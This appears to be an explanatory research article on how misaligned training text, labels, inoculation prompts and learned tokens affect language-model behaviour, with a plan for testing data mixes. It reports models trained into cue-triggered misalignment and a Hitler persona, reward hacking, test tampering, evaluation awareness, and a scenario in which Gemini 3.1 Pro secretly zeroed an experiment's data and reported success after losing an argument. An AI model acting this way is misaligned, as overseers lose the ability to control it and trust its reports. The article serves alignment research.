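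Programmers often ask for output in a fixed format, so a coding assistant could receive this cue every day. The team found the same pattern in DeepSeek-V3.1 with insecure code and with bad advice on computer security, where the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

Good text heavily outnumbers misaligned text in any real training set, so these results are a reason for caution about leaving misaligned text in. But even 5 percent is a very large share by pretraining standards, and the team added its examples at the end of training, in the assistant's own voice. The experiments don't show whether a few stray examples among trillions of tokens would have a detectable effect.

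### Correcting the model afterwards

A developer who discovers the problem late can then train the model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the coding cue was present, 0.41 percent of its answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions.

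This remedy worked much better than dilution, leaving 0.41 percent of answers misaligned compared with 22.3 percent. The 0.41 percent figure comes from at most 2,400 answers, so it represents about ten misaligned ones. The unmodified model gave none, so the correction was incomplete. Misalignment also persisted under the cue in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 corrective examples.

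The corrective conversations had nothing to do with programming. Including examples of good behaviour under coding prompts might have removed more of the misalignment, but a developer would first have to work out which prompts matter.

### Excuses that become triggers

Dubiński and colleagues also repeated the original training on insecure code that users had requested for a lesson, and confirmed that GPT-4.1 answered the ordinary questions well afterwards. When they surrounded the questions with remarks about preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, 7.1 percent of answers were misaligned, even though the remarks included a statement that the answer would not contain intentional errors. In one answer, the model told a user who asked about gender roles that women belong in the kitchen. GPT-4.1 models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with the same added text,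 so the classroom setting alone did not cause the misalignment. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3 percent of answers misaligned.

Inoculation prompts can become triggers too. The team trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. The model behaved well with no system prompt, but harmless system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers up to 31 percent of the time, depending on the prompt. The same prompts did not cause misalignment in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

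Another experiment mixed 3,000 ordinary training examples with 90 questions that shared an unusual format and had answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for a favourite composer. When later prompts used that format, a model trained without inoculation said its name was Hitler 31 percent of the time. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". With no system prompt, seven of the ten said this in at most 1 percent of answers, but one still said it often. When the researchers restored the instruction, the rate was close to 100 percent except in that one model.

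Some of those nine models also claimed to be Hitler after the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters". They seem to have associated the persona with the instruction's wording more than with its meaning. Models trained without inoculation never made the claim under the exact instruction, so with that prompt inoculation had a worse result than leaving the examples unlabelled. A different instruction, about answering as a well-known twentieth-century person, produced a much narrower trigger. The team therefore treats these results as examples of what can happen, not as a typical pattern.

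### Using the model's own answers or reasoning

In all of those experiments, the models were trained on bad answers they hadn't generated themselves. Anthropic's models generated their own during reinforcement learning, which may explain why inoculation worked better for them. If a model has already produced an answer under an instruction, the instruction makes that answer likely, so the push of 1 − p is small.

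Dubiński and colleagues tested this by asking models to answer trivia questions wrongly. One answer was that Mars is the eleventh planet from the Sun. They fine-tuned each model on its own wrong answers or on another model's, always with the instruction in the prompt. They ran similar comparisons with insecure code and bad security advice requested for teaching. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers to the eight questions when the prompt included the instruction or a classroom setting like the one in training.

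| Model and data | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1% | 15.1% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B, bad security advice for teaching | 3.3% | 1.3% |

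The benefit ranged from complete to almost none. A finer comparison suggests that the effect is gradual. The team collected wrong answers from five models and ranked them by how surprising they were to the model being trained. As the answers became more surprising, DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the instruction rose from 0.2 to 8.7 percent, then dipped slightly for the most surprising set. Qwen3-32B's rate rose from 2.7 to 15.8 percent over the same range. Without inoculation in training, even the answers least surprising to DeepSeek produced a high rate, so the improvement was not simply due to familiar answers teaching a model less.

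Written reasoning might also help, because it can record why the model is giving a bad answer, for example that the user asked for one. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on wrong answers together with another model's reasoning, its rate under the instruction was 3.1 percent, compared with 6.3 percent when it trained on the same answers without the reasoning. The team also compares the 3.1 percent with 18.4 percent from an earlier run without reasoning, but this comparison is less fair because the earlier answers had at most eight words and the new ones had at least 20. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 17.0 percent.

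The production result is therefore plausible, and these experiments don't contradict it. Anthropic's models wrote their own attempts, reasoned before answering, and learned to reward hack, which may be less associated with evil than insecure code or a Nazi persona. But these experiments did not use reinforcement learning, and MacDiarmid and colleagues ran their main tests without the inoculation prompt, so it is still unknown whether that prompt would act as a trigger in a production model.

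### A new token for misaligned behaviour

Ordinary words make poor markers because they also appear in harmless prompts, where they can trigger the bad behaviour. An invented token would never appear by accident, and the developer can block the model from producing it. But a new token means nothing to the model, so it can't make bad behaviour less surprising. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (September 2026), O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the model the token's meaning during midtraining.

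They wrote roughly 300 million tokens of documents describing a "quarantine" mode, named by the new token, in which developers let AIs misbehave so that researchers can study them. Most of the documents contained a transcript and a comment on it. In one, a user describes jaw pain and a heavy left arm, which can be signs of a heart attack, and the AI recommends rest and ibuprofen. A researcher explains in a note that, outside quarantine mode, the AI would have sent the user to emergency care. Other documents covered deception, self-preservation and help for malicious users.

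The team trained a 120-billion-parameter base model on these documents and an equal amount of text it had already seen. They did not penalize the model for failing to predict the new token, so it learned to read the token without learning to write it. They then fine-tuned the model on 200,000 ordinary conversations, followed by 18,447 conversations with dangerous medical, financial or sports advice. Each of these harmful conversations had a system prompt that placed the assistant in the special mode, using one of 64 wordings.

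Without the token, the model gave harmful advice in reply to 21 percent of new questions, compared with 49 percent for a model that had the same prompts but no documents. Broader misalignment also fell. The model kept harmless habits more than harmful ones. When the team rewrote the bad advice in German or Shakespearean English, the model kept much of the style in ordinary use. Inoculation prompting reduced harmful advice further.

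Some of the benefit had little to do with what the documents described. The researchers also wrote documents in which the special mode made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or had no effect. These lowered harmful advice by about 9 points and broader misalignment by about 13 on average, compared with about 32 and 20 for the documents about unsafe behaviour. The existence of a special context may therefore account for much of the drop in broader misalignment.

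The boundary also leaked. The next table shows what happened when the system prompt named a mode in ordinary English, without the token.

| System prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| AI assistant, no mode named | 21% | 17% |
| "Sandbox" mode | 38% | 27% |
| "Simulation" mode | 43% | 33% |
| "Quarantine" mode | 51% | 37% |

Developers run AI systems in sandboxes and simulations, so these words could appear in a model's normal work. The word "quarantine" removed most of the protection, even though the documents used it only in the token's name.

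O'Brien and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. With the full mix of documents, every run showed almost no bad behaviour when tested without the token, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one run. This suggests an advantage for the new token, though luck may have played a part, because a model trained on a fresh set of documents of the same size did far worse. The models also handled negation poorly, since in three runs a prompt saying that the assistant was not in the special mode never fully prevented the bad behaviour.

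When training also rewarded following precise formatting instructions, misbehaviour became partly associated with the formatting. The models trained with the token then gave more misaligned answers to test questions with similar instructions, while the models trained with inoculation prompting hardly changed.

More documents did not reliably help. In a series of supervised runs, the rate of harmful advice was lowest with 300 million tokens, at 26 percent, and rose to 38 percent with 1.8 billion. The researchers tuned their method on one size of model and cannot satisfactorily explain why it is so sensitive. They tested it only on single questions, not on long tasks. They also knew exactly which training stage contained the bad examples, which a developer often would not.

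### Does labelled text always raise misbehaviour?

The answer depends on which models are compared. The next table gives rates of broad misalignment for models trained with no bad fine-tuning examples, with unlabelled ones and with labelled ones.

| Experiment | Test prompt | No bad examples | Unlabelled | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, insecure code by Claude | Ordinary | Near 0% | 57.7% | 0.2% |
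| The same | Classroom setting | Near 0% | 64.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-4.1, its own insecure code | Classroom setting | Near 0% | 44.5% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | Exact inoculation prompt | 0% | 18–25% | 0.2–8.7% |
| 120-billion-parameter model, harmful advice | Ordinary | 2% | 41% | 17% |
| The same | "Quarantine" mode | 2% | Not reported | 37% |

For GPT-4.1, the column for no bad examples comes from a related experiment with secure code. For the other models, it comes from the same model before fine-tuning on the bad examples.

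With one exception, the models in the table trained on labelled bad examples did better than those trained on unlabelled ones, often by a wide margin. The exception is the Hitler persona, where the exact training instruction made the labelled models worse than the unlabelled ones. A developer who has to train on bad examples would usually do better to label them.

Training on labelled bad examples usually did some harm compared with training on none. The harm sometimes showed under ordinary prompts, as with the harmful advice, and sometimes only with the right cue. This suggests that labelled misaligned text usually teaches some misbehaviour, but not always, because GPT-4.1 showed no misalignment after training on its own insecure code in a classroom setting. However, that test used only eight questions and one kind of cue, and nobody can test every prompt that might act as a trigger.

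All these rows measure the effect of bad examples in fine-tuning. The closest evidence on labelled text in pretraining is the 2 percent figure for the 120-billion-parameter model. That model had already trained on 300 million tokens of documents that each attributed dangerous or deceptive AI behaviour to the special mode. After ordinary post-training, it gave no harmful advice and showed 2 percent broader misalignment, and the "quarantine", "sandbox" and "simulation" prompts made no difference. So a large amount of labelled misaligned text did not by itself produce much visible misbehaviour. But O'Brien and colleagues do not give the matching figure for a model without the documents, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed.

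These experiments are only part of the research on labels, and most used datasets in which bad examples were common. A direct test for pretraining would train three models on the same web text, with the misaligned documents removed for one, left unlabelled for another and labelled for the third. The researchers would then need to test all three with and without prompts that resemble the labels.

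## Choosing a data mix and testing the result

Published experiments can't tell a developer which data mix to use, because the results depend on the kind of text, the behaviour in question and the training that follows. The developer can run its own comparison in six steps:

1. Name the behaviour to prevent.
2. Sort the relevant text into descriptions, demonstrations and harmful web text.
3. Choose which treatments of that text to compare.
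4. Train models that differ only in the treatment.
5. Test them after every later stage of training.
6. Decide, using rules written down before the results come in.

### A plan with five arms

Suppose a company worries that its coding agent will tamper with tests and then report that they all pass. Unlike "misalignment" in general, this behavior is specific enough to filter for and measure. The company's web data contains articles about AI systems that cheat, its agent records contain a few cases of cheating, and its forum data contains advice on defrauding employers. If the company changed all three at once, it couldn't tell which change mattered, so it varies only the articles and tests the agent records separately in fine-tuning, where experiments cost far less.

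The plan has five arms, meaning five versions of the training data:

| Arm | Treatment of articles about cheating AIs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | They stay as they are |
| Removed | Other text takes their place |
| Labelled | A special token comes before each one |
| Rewritten | New versions keep the facts and explain why the cheating was wrong |
| Aligned documents added | The articles stay, alongside new documents in which AIs face the same temptation and report the problem |

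The removed arm leaves out only the misaligned articles and keeps neutral and favourable writing about AI, unlike the filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained. Someone should read samples of both the kept and the removed text, since the filter may miss subtler cases.

Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours on H100 chips for each full run, so five arms would take about 100,000 hours. At their price of $1.75 an hour, that is $175,000. A cheaper plan starts every arm from the same pretrained model and varies only the midtraining data. Midtraining accounted for 50 billion of their 550 billion tokens, which gives

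5 × 20,000 × 50/550 ≈ 9,000 hours,

or about $16,000. This is only an estimate based on the share of tokens. It leaves out the shared pretrained model, which would take another 18,000 hours or so if the company didn't already have one. It also leaves out post-training, and midtraining may cost more per token because it uses longer passages.

Branching this late can't show what would happen if the articles were missing from pretraining, because every branch has already learned from them. It also can't test a label or a rewrite that is present from the start. Timing may even reverse a result, as it seemed to with the misaligned documents Tice and colleagues tested. If removal does better in the late comparison, the company could pay for two full runs, one with unchanged data and one with filtered data.

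Training smaller models would save more, but the results may not carry over to larger ones. *DataDecide* (2025) compared 25 sets of pretraining data and found that results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two sets would be better for a billion-parameter model about 80 percent of the time. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that rankings of data based on small models are much more reliable when those models are trained with unusually small update steps. Both papers tested general ability or prediction, not misbehaviour. Baines and colleagues found that documents that changed larger models had no effect on the smallest one they tried, so finding no difference between arms in a small model is weak evidence that none exists.

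The articles may also be too rare for any treatment to matter. Even the billions of tokens that Tice and colleagues added had only a small effect on their base model. To make an effect easier to detect, the company could add the same extra articles to the unchanged, labelled and rewritten arms, but the experiment would then measure the effect of more articles than the company's real data contains.

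### Controls

Every arm should train on the same number of tokens. If the company removes 100 million tokens of articles, it should replace them with the same amount of other text, preferably text the model hasn't trained on. Aligned documents should also replace ordinary text rather than be added to it, so that the model doesn't get more training.

The company also needs a sixth model, trained on neutral documents that have the same writer and formats as the aligned ones but cover a topic such as building inspection. If these documents reduce cheating as much as the aligned ones do, the message about AI isn't responsible for the reduction.

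Training examples that are each reasonable can together teach a model a bad habit. When Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of vague requests, the model began asking for clarification about "What is 1+1?" The team now has a model scan batches of synthetic data for recurring patterns, merge the findings and count how often each pattern appears. In one test, the team removed examples that opened by validating the user's feelings. The share of replies that opened this way fell from 26 to 20 percent, but the score on the related safety test hardly moved, so safety scores alone would not have revealed the change in style.

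Several random seeds are necessary to separate the effect of the data from luck. If runs on identical data vary with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the difference between two arms with k runs each is

s × √(2/k).

If s were 5 points, for example, that would be about 7 points with one run per arm and 3.5 points with four. *AutoData* (2026) uses four runs, training small models on the same text and changing only the seed. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but behaviour tied to a cue may vary more. Dubiński and colleagues gave the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!" to models that had been inoculated against the Hitler persona and differed only in their seed. Some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in up to 90 percent of answers.

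Running three seeds for each of the five arms would take about 27,000 hours with late branching, which is still less than two full runs. A company that can't do that many runs should at least repeat the unchanged arm to learn how large a difference chance can produce.

The test scenarios should differ from anything in the documents and preferably come from a different writer. Google DeepMind trained on single requests for difficult advice, then tested with long conversations, hostile questioning and tasks that required tools.

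Finally, the company should check that its tests can detect the fault. It could fine-tune one copy of the model on records of test tampering and confirm that it scores badly. Tice and colleagues similarly gave their multiple-choice questions to models with emergent misalignment, which chose the bad action far more often than before.

### How many answers a test needs

A common test of emergent misalignment asks eight questions 100 times each. Suppose none of the 800 answers is bad. If the answers are independent and the true rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)⁸⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

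p = 1 − 0.05^(1/800) ≈ 0.37 percent.

The test therefore rules out rates above about 0.4 percent with 95 percent confidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends publishing this upper limit instead of saying only that no failures occurred.

However, 100 answers to the same question are rarely independent. A standard correction divides the number of answers by

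1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike they are. If ρ is 0.1, the 800 answers are worth only about 73 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 4 percent. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but it shows why 800 different questions would be far better than eight. A few repeats are still useful. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a single answer from Llama 3.1 8B gave the wrong impression for about 7.5 percent of prompts, and three answers per prompt brought this below 5 percent.

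Misbehaviour tied to a cue is much harder to find. Suppose that a cue draws out misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time, as a mention of the maritime industry did in the recipe experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, and that it appears in 1 percent of prompts. If the model behaves well without it, the overall rate is 0.043 percent, and a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad answer requires

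n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.00043) ≈ 7,000 answers.

A test with 800 independent answers would find nothing about 71 percent of the time. Comparing two arms takes more answers still:

| Aim | Cue in 1% of prompts | Cue in every prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of at least one bad answer | 7,000 | 69 |
| 80% chance of detecting that one arm has half the other's rate | 86,000 per arm | 830 per arm |

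The figures for comparing arms use a one-sided 5 percent significance threshold. The same calculation gives Kaur's figure of about 3,700 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent.

Tests therefore have to include cues from the training data. For the coding company, these would include the special token, ordinary words with a similar meaning, opposite instructions, and the layout of its agent records. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know about the bad examples is unlikely to guess the cues. Outside testers would need access to the training data, or at least a good description of it.

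*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often a known, rare failure occurs with less work than measuring it directly. The researchers compare a model's token probabilities before and after safety fine-tuning. They reverse the change and exaggerate it until the failure becomes common, measure the rate there, and use it to calculate the rates in the original models. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. About 1,000 labelled answers were enough to estimate rates as low as 1 in 100,000. The method needs a failure defined in advance and a set of prompts to test, so it can't discover an unknown cue.

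### What each test can show

| Test | Can show | Can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Which action a model picks across thousands of situations, even if the model is small | Whether it would act that way with tools and a task to finish |
| Open conversation | Bad answers that no list of options includes, and changes under pressure from a user | Conduct during long tasks |
| Agent tasks | What a model does when cheating would help it | Rare behaviour, because each run is expensive |
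| Prompts with training cues | Misbehaviour tied to a label, format or subject | Misbehaviour tied to cues nobody tried |
| Repeats after benign fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Whether differences between arms last | The effect of other kinds of later training |
| Checks for awareness of being tested | Whether a good score might depend on recognising the test | That a model which mentions no test hasn't recognised one |

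No single test is enough, since the differences that OpenAI saw on multiple-choice questions mostly disappeared in conversation and agent tasks.

Agent tests also require a larger model. Tice and colleagues say that their 6.9-billion-parameter models cannot carry out long tasks with tools. The coding company could use models of that size for the question and conversation tests, then repeat the most promising arms at about 32 billion parameters. If the compute needed rises in proportion to model size, midtraining the larger model would take roughly 8,400 hours per arm.

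The impossible coding problems that OpenAI used suit this company well. For less familiar situations, it could use simulated workplaces like those in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). The paper uses Petri, an open tool in which one AI model plays the users and surroundings for another. In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory has objected to an experiment and lost the argument. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and did so secretly in 11. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and reported that the experiment had completed successfully.

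Ten other models never interfered secretly, but with 20 runs each, a model's true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario by trying versions on particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that the scenario is worse at eliciting the behaviour from it. To compare arms fairly, the company should fix its scenarios before testing any arm, or search equally hard for failures in each.

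A model can seem well behaved only because it lacks the ability to misbehave. Google DeepMind sometimes made a model worse at using tools by accident, and such a model may invent an excuse for not acting. A company comparing data mixes should therefore also give the model from each arm of the experiment harmless tasks that need the same tools.

### Repeating the tests after later training

Every arm should go through the same reinforcement learning, including some tasks in which cheating earns a high score. Experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that such training can bring out differences that were almost invisible beforehand.

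It helps to test at several points in training. On OpenAI's multiple-choice questions, the model trained on misaligned documents first improved during reinforcement learning and then got worse, so the apparent effect depended on when OpenAI measured it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) more simply compares how often models exploit flaws in their tasks before and after reinforcement learning.

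Developers should also test the effect of benign fine-tuning separately. Tice and colleagues reported in an early draft that it moved their models back towards the rates of misalignment they had before post-training, but their revised paper found no such reversion. Until someone explains the change, developers shouldn't assume either result for their own models.

### Checking whether models recognise the tests

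If aligned documents make a model better at noticing tests, a possibility that OpenAI raised, they will look more effective than they are.

The simplest check is to count how often a model's written reasoning mentions being tested. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the rate rose from 20 to 80 percent over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a model because it mentioned being tested so often.

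A low count is less informative, since models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely, even when they never mention it. Awareness doesn't always improve behaviour, though. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 7 of the 12 runs where it mentioned a possible test and 4 of the 8 where it didn't.

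The company could ask the model from each arm to sort transcripts into tests and real use, to see whether the aligned documents made the model better at this. A stronger check is to use real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. In these conversations, the new models suspected a test about as often as in real use, and much less often than in ordinary safety tests. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time.

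This kind of prediction is less reliable when tools are involved. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show calculator hacking, a kind of reward hacking, in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, so a coding company would have to reproduce its users' files and tools with some care.

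### Making the decision

With four treatments, six kinds of test and three stages of training, the company would make 72 comparisons with the unchanged arm. At the usual 5 percent threshold, three or four would look significant by chance. It should therefore choose one or two main tests in advance, such as the rate of cheating on impossible coding problems after reinforcement learning, with and without cues.

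The coding company should also decide how large a difference must be to matter. Chen and colleagues count a failure as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. The company could use a similar rule and also require the difference to exceed the variation between seeds.

| Pattern of results | Decision |
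|---|---|
| The removed arm cheats least on agent tasks, and the advantage survives reinforcement learning | Remove the articles from midtraining, and pay for two full runs before filtering pretraining |
| The removed arm cheats less at first, but misbehaves more widely once training rewards cheating | Keep the information, and choose between rewriting and adding aligned documents |
| The labelled arm does well on ordinary prompts and badly on prompts with cues | Don't rely on the label; remove or rewrite the articles |
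| The rewritten arm behaves as well as the removed arm and knows more about AI | Rewrite |
| Aligned documents help and neutral documents don't | Add the aligned documents |
| Aligned and neutral documents help equally | Investigate the style and format before paying for more aligned documents |
| Arms differ only on multiple-choice questions | Leave the mix alone until agent tests on a larger model show a difference |
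| Differences disappear after later training | Change the later training first |
| An arm does better in tests but not in replayed conversations | Suspect that it recognises the tests, and make them more realistic |
| No arm differs by more than the seeds do | Leave the text as it is if the tests could have detected a difference that matters; otherwise collect more answers |
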